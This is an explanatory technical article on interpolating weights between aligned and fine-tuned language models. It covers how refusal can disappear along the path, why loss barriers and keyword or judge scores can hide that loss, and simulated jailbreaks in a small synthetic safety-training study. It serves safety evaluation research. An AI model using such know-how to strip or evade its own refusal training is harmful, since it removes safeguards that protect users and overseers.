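# Linear interpolation between aligned and fine-tuned language models, and the loss of refusal along the path

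## How two models are interpolated and how refusal is measured between them

Linear interpolation makes a new language model from two existing ones by taking a weighted average of their corresponding parameters. Each weighting gives a different model on the straight line between the originals. This requires no training or data. Researchers use it to blend the abilities of two models, to move a fine-tuned model back towards its starting point, and to study what training changed. It becomes a safety question when one of the original models refuses harmful requests and the other does not, because there is no simple way to predict how the models between them will behave from the behaviour of the originals.

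A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It computes the prediction using numbers called parameters, or weights, and most models in this literature have between 1 and 13 billion of them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it on examples of following instructions and refusing harmful requests, or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Here, fine-tuning means any further training of the aligned model on new data, harmful or benign.

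*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the released checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of about 440 harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. For the instruction-following version, the rate was 3.0% after supervised training, 5.3% after a round of preference training and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Any two of these checkpoints could be the endpoints for interpolation.

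### The formula

Write the two checkpoints as θ_A and θ_B, each a long list of numbers in the same order. The interpolated model is

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_A + α θ_B

where α, the interpolation coefficient, is the share of the second model. Multiplying out the bracket gives θ_A − α θ_A + α θ_B, which is the same as

θ(α) = θ_A + α (θ_B − θ_A).

The bracket in this second form is the weight difference, so interpolating means starting at A and moving a fraction α of the way to B. When B is a fine-tuned version of A, the weight difference is the change made by fine-tuning, called a task vector.

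Suppose a model has only two parameters, with θ_A = (2, −1) and θ_B = (4, 3). The weight difference is (2, 4), so the model is (2.5, 0) at α = 0.25 and (3, 1) at α = 0.5. The same formula also works when α is below 0 or above 1, which is called extrapolation. At α = 1.5 the model is (5, 5), which is beyond B by half the distance from A to B. At α = −0.5 it is (1, −3), which is the same distance beyond A on the side away from B.

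The average only makes sense if the same position in both lists does the same job. Both models need the same architecture so that the lists have the same length and layout. They also need the same tokenizer, the table that cuts text into numbered tokens, because each token has its own row of weights and a mismatch would average the rows of unrelated tokens. Normally the models need a common ancestor too. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks that started from different random weights may have learned much the same thing but stored it in different positions. For that case, Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, developed a method that puts the networks' units in a shared order before averaging.

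Two models with a common ancestor inherit its ordering of neurons. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared two releases of Qwen3-4B, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that writes out its reasoning first. The cosine similarity between their weights was above 0.99 in every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. Methods such as *ThinkSwitch* (2026) and *GRIP* (2026) therefore use paired checkpoints from one model family. Even when two models share an ancestor, the loss can still rise along the path between them and form a loss barrier.

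Averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs. Take the two parameters above as a network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and feed it x = 1:

- A outputs −2 and B outputs 12, so the average of the outputs is 5.
- The model with the averaged weights, (3, 1), outputs 3.

The two weights multiply each other, so the output along the line is −2 + 6α + 8α², which is a curve. A real model has dozens of layers of such products and generates tokens one at a time, so a small numerical change can change the opening word and, with it, the rest of the response.

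When Yang and colleagues interpolated the weights of the two Qwen3-4B models with coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the Thinking model, 0%, 64% and 100% of responses contained a reasoning trace. Running both models and picking the Thinking model's response with those probabilities would give 30%, 50% and 70%. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks changed much more gradually, from 78.4% at a coefficient of 0 to 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% at the three intermediate points and 88.2% at 1. So a behavior can appear over a short range of coefficients while general ability changes gradually. That range also varies between pairs of models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0%, 18% and 79% of responses contained a trace at the same three coefficients.

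### Scoring a path

To draw a refusal curve, a researcher picks a grid of α values, builds the model at each one and runs all of them on the same prompts. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 20 steps and drew its curves from the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests counted as answered, and the term is used even when the requests are made without any special attack. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a response can also be off the subject or unreadable. The prompt format matters too, since a base model and its aligned version usually use different chat templates.

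The evaluation also needs a set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports both ASR and over-refusal for every setting in its grid. The grid is for steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs rather than its weights, but the format would suit interpolation just as well. Many safety evaluations don't measure over-refusal. Latif and colleagues tested 32 benign requests, but their rubric counted a refusal as safe, so they state that over-refusal went unmeasured.

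The third component is a test of general ability, because a blended model that no longer refuses may have lost other abilities too. Some researchers use this test to choose the coefficient. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) blends adversarially trained models with their originals, using the largest coefficient up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, within 0.05 of the original model's. The resulting coefficients were 0.2 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, 0.5 for its Instruct version and 0.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

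Ability scores alone can give a false sense of precision. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tested four coefficients between a 135-million-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version on six ability tasks. Mean scores ranged from 0.4133 to 0.4150, with the worst at α = 0.75 and the best at the next coefficient, 0.875. That pattern looks like noise, and the paper calls the difference too small to establish a general benefit. The selection also ignored chat behaviour, so a model picked this way could have almost any refusal rate.

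### Keywords, judges and gibberish

Keyword scoring searches each response for stock phrases and counts it as a refusal if it finds one. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "an AI language model". It also includes "I do not" and "I don't", which appear in many answers that comply with the request. In that paper, human reviewers read the responses after the string match, a step that most users of keyword lists skip. Keyword scoring is attractive because it is fast, which is the reason Peng and colleagues give for using it.

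String matching counts any response without a listed phrase as a successful attack, whatever the response contains. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compared automated scores with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. String matching scores were 0.484 too high on average, and the method's ranking of attacks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so it tended to put them in the wrong order.

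A subtler error, and probably a worse one for interpolation, is a refusal detector that misses more refusals in some models than in others. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) compares several trained versions of a model, using a keyword match on the first 200 characters of each response. The match missed between 7% and 30.5% of real refusals depending on the version, and it missed most where the reported refusal rate was lowest. Part of the reported difference between versions therefore came from the detector. The same could happen along an interpolation path, where a blended model that still refuses, but in new words, would be counted as no longer refusing.

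The alternative to substring matching is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the response and labels the result. Judges match human labels much better. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator labeled 185 responses, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal. A substring detector missed most of the unsafe cases and most soft refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that two standard judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, agreed with human labels 89.5% and 88.3% of the time.

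These figures do not carry over well to other sets of responses, though. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a popular judge, matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). In the retokenization study, however, only 39 of 56 responses that the same judge had marked unsafe were harmful compliance. Nine did not address the request, seven were refusals and one was degenerate text. Because accuracy depends on both the judge and the responses, checking a judge at the two ends of a line gives little information about its accuracy in the middle.

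Judges also disagree about how many responses are unsafe. When Latif and colleagues had three judges score the same responses, the unsafe rate was about 23% with a Claude Haiku judge, 16% with a GPT judge and 11% with a Claude Opus judge. They report that the three judges rank checkpoints almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but each judge gives a different order for the three OLMo checkpoints they show as examples. The same judge should score every point on a curve, and curves from different judges should not share an axis.

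The scoring rules can give opposite results on incoherent text. Peng and colleagues moved LLaMA2-7B-chat a long way in a random direction and asked it for a tutorial on computer viruses. At one extreme the response began "group, and the un-verification of the system". That contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword rule counts it as a successful attack. The judge in the latent-perturbation study is instructed to label nonsensical but harmless text as safe, so it would label the same response safe. The keyword detector also made the reverse error when Peng and colleagues gave the LLaMA2-7B base model the aligned model's chat template. The model repeated the system prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal.

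Latif and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. At 1.6, the highest setting they tried on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, SORRY-Bench's judge scored 0.0% of harmful requests as fulfilled. At the same setting, Llama Guard 2 gave its highest unsafe rate of the sweep, 7.5%, on a different prompt set, AILuminate. They interpret the 0.0% as a sign of degenerate output rather than safety.

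A third label helps with responses that fit neither of the usual two. *SpeechJBB* (2026) separates refused, jailbroken and deflected responses, although its judge prompt still treats an empty response as a refusal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) labels responses safe, unsafe or invalid. Among responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a GPT-4o judge marked none invalid in English and 94 of 311 in Swahili. With only two labels, those 94 would have been counted as safe or unsafe, and they outnumber the safe Swahili responses. On a line between models, the risk of such mislabelling is greatest in the middle and beyond the ends, which is also where the interesting results are. Peng and colleagues checked for this problem and found that Llama Guard 2 gave curves of the same shape as their keyword matching, and that text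 from the perturbed models stayed fluent except at the extremes.

### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model produces a trace and then a final answer, and the two can differ. The trace may work out how to do something dangerous before the answer declines to help. With an open-weight model the user sees both. Latif and colleagues therefore score three things, where "harmful" means that a judge finds substantive help with the request:

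- *Ans*: is the final answer harmful?
- *Any*: is the trace or the answer harmful, judging each separately?
- *Full*: is the complete response harmful, judged in one call?

In the example above, Ans is 0 and Any is 1. Full should also be 1, but it comes from a separate call to the judge, which is not always consistent. Among 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the judge marked 41 as safe overall but marked the answers within them as unsafe.

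Whether an effect is statistically significant can depend on the measure. When Latif and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode without changing its weights, Ans rose by 1.7 percentage points, which narrowly missed significance, while Any rose by 5.2 points, which was highly significant.

Some responses never reach a final answer, and these do not count as refusals. VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and most of the unfinished responses were long loops of repeated text. Of the 765 answers, 140 were unsafe, or 18.3%. Dividing by all 1,200 prompts would lower the rate to 11.7% without any change in the model's behaviour. Latif and colleagues therefore compute Ans over recorded answers only and report the share of prompts that got one.

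When a direct-answer model is interpolated toward a reasoning model, the reasoning trace appears partway along the path. In the Qwen3-4B pair, traces went from appearing in no outputs to appearing in all of them between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. Any and Full curves therefore cover more text at the upper end of this range, so they can rise even if the final answers stay the same.

### How much a refusal rate can wobble

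If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points with 80 prompts and 2.2 with 520, so the intervals are about ±11 and ±4.3 points.

This formula fails near the ends of the scale, where aligned models live. A model that refuses all 80 prompts would get an error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Latif and colleagues use for their audit, avoids this. Its centre is (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) and its half-width is z/(1 + z²/n) · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²), with z = 1.96. It gives:

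| Observed refusal rate | 95% interval, 80 prompts | 95% interval, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.4–100% | 99.3–100% |
| 90% | 81.5–94.8% | 87.1–92.3% |
| 50% | 39.3–60.7% | 45.7–54.3% |

Peng and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 of 5.0% on the first 80 AdvBench prompts (4 responses, confidence interval 2.0–12.2%) and 2.5% on all 520 (13 responses, 1.5–4.2%). These intervals overlap, so the lower rate on the full set is weak evidence of a real difference. Eighty prompts are enough to show a jump in ASR from near 0% to near 100%, but too few to establish a five-point dip somewhere along the curve.

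Two points on the same line are easier to compare than the table suggests, because both models are given the same prompts. The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. If six prompts change from refused to answered between neighbouring α values and none changes back, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. With five such prompts it is 0.063. A change of six prompts moves the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points on a set of 80 prompts and by 1.2 points on a set of 520.

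These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, not for judge error or variation between runs. Runs vary even when the model always takes its most likely token. Latif and colleagues ran OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT this way twice on SORRY-Bench. Only 63% of the responses matched exactly, and the unsafe rate was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other.

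## When the models in between work, and what that says about safety

A refusal curve is informative only where the blended models still work as language models. Two networks can each perform well while the average of their weights produces gibberish. Researchers check for this by measuring the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.69 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise appreciably along the straight line between their weights. If it does, there is a loss barrier.

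### Shared training keeps models connected

The standard test comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), a study of image classifiers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same data in different random orders. Then they interpolated between the two finished networks at 30 values of α. They subtracted the mean error of the two endpoints from the highest error on the line, and counted the networks as connected if the difference was under 2 percentage points.

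When the copies split at the very start of training, all but the smallest network failed the test, with error in the middle of the line rising to the level of random guessing. A slightly later split fixed this. ResNet-20, a small network, needed 3% of its training before the split, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. The results hardly changed when Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of two networks a full training run after the split, which suggests that the later copies didn't stay connected only because they had less time to drift apart.

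Fine-tuned models usually share far more than 20% of their training, because they split only after pretraining. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained image model sit in the same basin, a region of low loss with no barrier across it. Two networks trained from scratch on the same task had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

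An approximation in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) helps to explain why closeness matters. Write d for the weight difference θ_B − θ_A, and H_A and H_B for the curvature of the loss around each end (the matrices of second derivatives). The height of the barrier at α is then roughly

½ α(1 − α) · dᵀ [α H_A + (1 − α) H_B] d.

With a single parameter and equal curvature h at both ends, the height of the barrier at the midpoint is h·d²/8, where d is the distance between the models. Doubling the distance quadruples the barrier if the curvature stays the same. But the barrier also depends on curvature, so a move of length 1 with curvature 4 gives the same barrier, 0.5, as a move of length 100 with curvature 0.0004. Two models can therefore be far apart and still connect if they differ mostly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The formula leaves out higher-order terms, so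 it works best for models that are close together. It also assumes that both ends are at a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue when the loss concerns refusal.

### Rival definitions of a barrier

Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two ends from the peak. With loss in place of error, their barrier is

max L(θ(α)) − ½ (L_A + L_B).

*BUMP* (2026) gives the same definition with a condition attached, that the two ends have about equal loss. Many later comparisons drop the condition. An alternative is to subtract the loss of the worse end:

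max L(θ(α)) − max(L_A, L_B).

The two formulas agree when the ends have equal loss. Suppose instead that the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at one end to 5 at the other, so that the peak is at the worse end. The first definition gives 5 − 2.55 = 2.45, which looks like a large barrier, and the second gives 0. Whenever the loss along a path never exceeds the loss at its worse end, the first definition gives half the difference between the losses at the two ends.

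A third definition compares the loss at each point with the chord, the straight line between the two end losses, and takes the largest excess. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) adds a stricter version, the convexity gap, which is the largest excess over the chord of any stretch of the path. It detects a hump on the way up to an end with much higher loss. The table applies all four definitions to paths whose loss starts at 0.1 and ends at 5, with straight segments between the given points.

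| Loss along the path | Peak minus mean | Peak minus worse end | Excess over chord | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise | 2.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9 by α = 0.1, then a slow rise | 2.45 | 0 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| 0.1 until α = 0.9, then a steep rise | 2.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 at α = 0.3, 0.5 at α = 0.6, then a rise | 2.45 | 0 | 1.43 | 2.70 |

The first two definitions give the same result for these paths, although the blended models along them would behave very differently. A claim that two models are "connected" therefore means little without the definition used and the losses of the two endpoint models.

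### Recent tests on language models

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares two models fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. One was trained with evolution strategies, which at each step makes 30 randomly perturbed copies of the weights, scores them, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. The other was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients and compares several answers to the same question. After the fourth task, the first model was 173 units from the starting weights and the second was 1.84 units away, and the two had moved in nearly orthogonal directions.

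Hoy and colleagues still found no barrier when they tested α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, though five points could miss a narrow dip. Accuracy changed smoothly, and the blends often matched or beat both endpoints. They attribute this to evolution strategies moving mostly at random through directions that have little effect on the tasks. That fits the curvature formula, in which a long move through flat directions barely raises the loss.

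Those directions did affect performance on MMLU, however, a test of general knowledge. The evolution-strategies model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. The two models therefore differed by 4.5 points on a test outside their training tasks, although they connected smoothly on the tasks themselves.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports a "sharp" barrier, also for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model in six ways on the same pool of worked mathematics solutions, using LoRA, which learns a small low-rank change to each chosen weight matrix. The barrier lies on the path between two of the resulting models. One was trained with RIFT, a variant of supervised training that weights solutions by whether they are correct, and the other with DPO, which learns from pairs of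 a better and a worse solution. From the RIFT model to the DPO model, the loss rises from 2.25 to 8.64, passing through 3.82 and 7.06 after the midpoint.

The highest of these values is the loss of the DPO model. The barrier is about 3.2 if measured as the peak minus the mean of the two ends, and 0 if measured as the peak minus the worse end. Nikolich and colleagues also describe a line from a model with plain supervised training to one trained with an offline form of GRPO. The loss rises from 2.06 to 4.93 along this line, and they call the pair "one basin". The first measure would give a barrier of 1.4 here. The two lines differ in how much and how steeply the loss rises, but neither has a reported peak above its worse end.

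The choice of loss makes this barrier even harder to interpret. Nikolich and colleagues measured how much probability each model gives to the bare final answer immediately after a question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The DPO model has the worst loss of the six but the best accuracy, 93.5% against 87–88% for the others. It writes long solutions before answering, so it gives little probability to an answer that comes first. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that the loss depends on length, but still conclude that interpolation "destroys the solution". The reported numbers don't establish this, because the model with the worst loss on the line solves the problems very well. Measuring accuracy at the intermediate points would show whether interpolation harms problem solving.

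The same experiments show that the direction of an update is a poor guide to connectivity. Two supervised runs with different random seeds produced updates with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet the loss at the midpoint between two seeds rose by only 0.004. High cosine similarity between two models is also weak evidence that they are connected, because weights that both inherited can dominate the number, and a small difference in a sharply curved direction can still raise the loss. Yang and colleagues cite a similarity above 0.99 between their Instruct and Thinking models as evidence of connectivity, but their accuracy measurements along the line are much better evidence.

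Longer pretraining seems to help. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, worked with OLMo 2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained copies of each pretrained model further on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text, for 20 billion tokens in most cases and 10 billion at the largest size. They then interpolated between copies in steps of 0.1 and plotted the two relevant benchmark scores against each other. For pairs that included the mathematics model, the results were:

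- After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, blends of the 1B models scored below the straight line between the two ends.
- After 400 billion tokens, they fell roughly on it.
- After 4 trillion tokens, the 1B blends were slightly above it and the 7B blends clearly above. The 13B blends, after 5 trillion, were also clearly above.

Training one model on a mixture of the data still gave better results than interpolation at every size and budget they tried.

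Even when two models share an ancestor, the models in between can stop working if the later training is very long. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) interpolated between SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and checkpoints from a long fine-tune on mathematics, and found no pronounced drop in GSM8K accuracy. They did find severe barriers between Qwen2.5 base models and their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, whose further training was on the scale of pretraining. The first result is the closer precedent for a typical safety comparison, which is between an aligned model and a short fine-tune of it.

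Interpolation starts out much worse between models with no common ancestor. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) interpolated between pairs of separately trained Pythia models, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The 6.9B models each had a perplexity of about 13 on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, while the model at the midpoint between them had a perplexity of 558. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.)

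Much of this comes from the two models keeping their hidden units in different orders. Transformers have other freedoms of the same kind: attention heads can also swap places, and within a head one can multiply the value weights by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect by applying its inverse to the output weights. Li and Shen first match units and heads between the two models. They then adjust the remaining transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the blends, leaving what each end computes unchanged. Their barriers use peak minus mean, which is reasonable here because the ends have similar losses:

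| Pair | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These large reductions were measured on WikiText, the same text Li and Shen used to learn the transformations. Near the ends of the matched Pythia-1B line, perplexity drops to about 13, well below the 17.7 of either original model. This suggests that the procedure partly fits the blends to WikiText as well as aligning the models. Accuracy on other tests recovers much less. The matched blend, whose barrier on WikiText was 0.23, scored about 20 points below an original 1B model on two sets of science questions. On SciQ, the original model scored 83.9%, the matched blend 64.4% and the unmatched blend 35.5%. On the easy portion of ARC, the scores were 56.7%, 37.2% and 29.1%.

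### From average loss to refusal

None of these tests included harmful requests, and even a test that did include some could miss a complete loss of refusal. Define the refusal loss on a harmful request as −ln of the probability that the model begins with a set refusal phrase. A refusal loss of 0.1 means a probability of 90%, and a loss of 5 means 0.7%. If harmful requests make up a share s of the test items, then

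mean loss = (1 − s) × loss on the other items + s × refusal loss.

If s is 1% and the refusal loss rises from 0.1 to 5 while nothing else changes, the model goes from nearly always refusing to almost never refusing, but the mean loss rises by only 0.01 × 4.9 = 0.049. That is about a quarter of the barrier that remained between the matched Pythia-6.9B models. A 0.05 drop in loss on the other 99% of items would hide the increase. Counting errors instead of loss doesn't help, because even if every harmful request changed from a correct response to an incorrect one, the error rate would rise by 1 percentage point, which is within the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues allow.

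Testing on harmful requests alone removes the dilution, but what the barrier then reveals depends on the ends.

Suppose first that the model at one end of the line refuses and the model at the other complies, with refusal losses of 0.1 and 5. A model's output probabilities change continuously with its weights, so the probability of refusing must pass through one half somewhere on the line. The four paths in the earlier table illustrate four ways this could happen. On the second path, refusal has almost vanished by α = 0.1, while on the third it is intact until α = 0.9. Both paths have a peak minus mean of 2.45 and a peak minus worse end of 0, so neither number can be used to locate the crossing.

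The chord gives a slightly better bound. If the excess over the chord is 0, the refusal loss at α is at most 0.1 + 4.9α. This keeps the probability of refusing above one half for α up to 0.12 but guarantees nothing useful beyond that. The curvature formula cannot replace this bound, because a model that complies is not at a minimum of the refusal loss.

Suppose that both ends refuse, as two safety-trained versions of the same model might. A low barrier on general text is no evidence that the models between them refuse too, because refusal can collapse in the middle with hardly any effect on the average loss. A low barrier on harmful requests is some evidence, because it limits how many requests the model can become likely to answer. If the mean refusal loss is 0.1 at each end and the barrier is 0.05, the mean stays at or below 0.15 all along the line. Each request that the model refuses with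 a probability below one half has a refusal loss above 0.69, so there can be such a loss on at most 0.15/0.69, or 22%, of the requests at any one α.

This is a valid but loose bound, and it holds only for the requests and values of α tested. A low refusal loss implies that the model opens with the set phrase, but a high loss doesn't imply that it complies, because it may refuse in other words, much as the DPO model solved problems without giving the bare answer first. Counting refusals directly at each α avoids this problem.

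### Similar loss, different behavior

A barrier can still carry information about behavior. Juneja and colleagues used versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, fine-tuned from identical pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Most of the models did similarly well on the standard test, but on HANS, a diagnostic set built to expose shortcuts, some proved to rely on word overlap. Such a model accepts that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat" because the two sentences share most of their words.

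The models that used the shortcut connected well to each other, as did the models that avoided it, but barriers separated the two groups. This is an exception to the rule that fine-tunes of one model share a basin. The barrier, measured on ordinary test data, also pointed to a difference in behavior that the models' scores on that data mostly did not show.

The absence of a barrier was less informative. On lines between two shortcut models, loss on the diagnostic set, HANS, was substantially lower away from the endpoints, although accuracy did not consistently improve. The interpolated models therefore differed from both endpoints on HANS, even though there was no barrier on the standard set. Here the loss improved, but the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that. Juneja and colleagues also point out that an average of several models may not work even if every pair is connected, which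 matters when merging more than two.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studies the same question in image classifiers with deliberately planted shortcuts. The researchers added a small box to training images, whose position indicated the correct label, so a network could classify by the box and ignore the picture. They then fine-tuned the network on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept using the box.

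In one such experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on a set of images, 60% of which had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. The fine-tuned network scored 75.7% on images with no box, but it still relied on the box when one was present. Accuracy fell to 23.6% when they moved the box to a random position. When they kept the box and replaced the picture with one from a random class, the network gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. They then changed the training objective to force a barrier between the new network and the old one and to make the network respond similarly to images with and without a box. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, and agreement with the box on a random picture fell to 8.75%, about the level of guessing among ten classes.

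Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models with no linear connection, even after rearranging their units, must use different mechanisms. If this carries over to language models, a fine-tuned model that remains connected to its aligned original could easily have kept much of the original's way of refusing. However, they state that connected models may also use different mechanisms.

Suppose that two input features of a linear model, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data and that the correct output is their common value. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. The blend outputs (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂, which is correct on every example, so the loss on the data is 0 along the whole line. For the input (1, 0), where the features differ, the output falls from 1 to 0 as α goes from 0 to 1.

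## What happens between a base model and its safety-trained version

The simplest line to study runs from a base model at α = 0 to its developer's aligned version at α = 1. Along this line, refusal goes from weak or absent to strong.

Peng and colleagues interpolated between LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat and tested the resulting models on 80 AdvBench requests, using their keyword detector. They plotted the results without printing the values, so readers can see the shape of the curves but not the exact rates.

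LLaMA2-7B is prompted with plain text to continue, while the chat model is prompted with a template that marks the user's turn and opens with a system prompt. Switching templates partway along the line between the two models would mix up the effect of the weights with the effect of the prompt, so Peng and colleagues ran the whole line twice, once with plain text and once with the chat template. The chat model's attack success rate (ASR) was far below the base model's both times, so the template alone can't explain the drop.

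The check also exposed the base model's false refusals, mentioned earlier. The model repeats the system prompt, which warns against "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", wording that a keyword detector counts as a refusal. Blends close to the base model may well repeat the prompt too, so this curve is a poor guide to where real refusal begins. The plain-text curve avoids the problem, but few people would use a chat model with plain-text prompts.

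With the chat template, moving a short way from the chat model towards the base model left the ASR at the chat model's level. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because a handful of harmful training examples can remove refusal, which had suggested that moving an aligned model's weights in any direction might make it less safe. The flat stretch is evidence against this for one direction, and they later found similar stretches in random directions. The ASR may still vary slightly within a flat stretch, though, since a model that refuses all 80 requests could have a true ASR of more than 4%.

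LLaMA2-7B-chat differs from the base model in both instruction training and safety training, and Meta did not release a version with only instruction training. A blend near the base model might therefore fail to give harmful help simply because it is bad at following instructions.

### Isolating the safety stage in a small model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained their own model on an artificial language. Each input has two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stands for a one-to-one substitution of symbols, and the correct output is the text after both substitutions. The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random into longer strings.

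Each request combines a task token with one of the two kinds of text that the grammar produces. Whether the request is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, two are safe with both kinds of text, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. The model learns to refuse an unsafe request by outputting a special null token at every position.

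The model has about 3 million parameters in six transformer blocks. Jain and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps of pretraining and instruction tuning, then 10,000 steps of safety training by one of three methods. Supervised training uses only the desired output, while DPO also uses the undesired one. Their version of unlearning lowers the loss on the desired output while raising it on the undesired one.

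These results are percentages, measured at the higher of two learning rates. All columns except the null-token one give accuracy at carrying out the request.

| Method | Safe requests | Unsafe requests, null token | Unsafe requests | One safe and one unsafe task | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
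| Unlearning | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

The last three columns show simulated jailbreaks. The final one uses a task token that was left out of safety training but has the same function as one that was included, like a harmful request in a language that the safety data didn't cover.

The supervised model's reported rates of refusing unsafe requests (99.8%) and carrying them out (51.6%) can't both be true of the same requests. Jain and colleagues probably gave the model the earlier tokens of the target output when scoring each token. If so, the 51.6% measures how readily the model continues an unsafe answer already started for it, and supervised training did much less to prevent this than the other two methods.

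### What the safety change does to an input

Take one weight matrix and call it W before safety training and W + ΔW after it. For a given list of numbers a entering the matrix, the output at a point on the line is

(W + αΔW)a = Wa + αΔWa.

So α matters only through ΔWa. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into input directions vᵢ, output directions uᵢ and strengths σᵢ, which gives

ΔWa = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ.

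An input with almost no component along the strong vᵢ produces nearly the same output whatever α is. For example, if ΔW has a single direction v with strength 2, then at α = 1 the change adds 0.1 to the output for an input a with v · a = 0.05, and 1.6 for one with v · a = 0.8.

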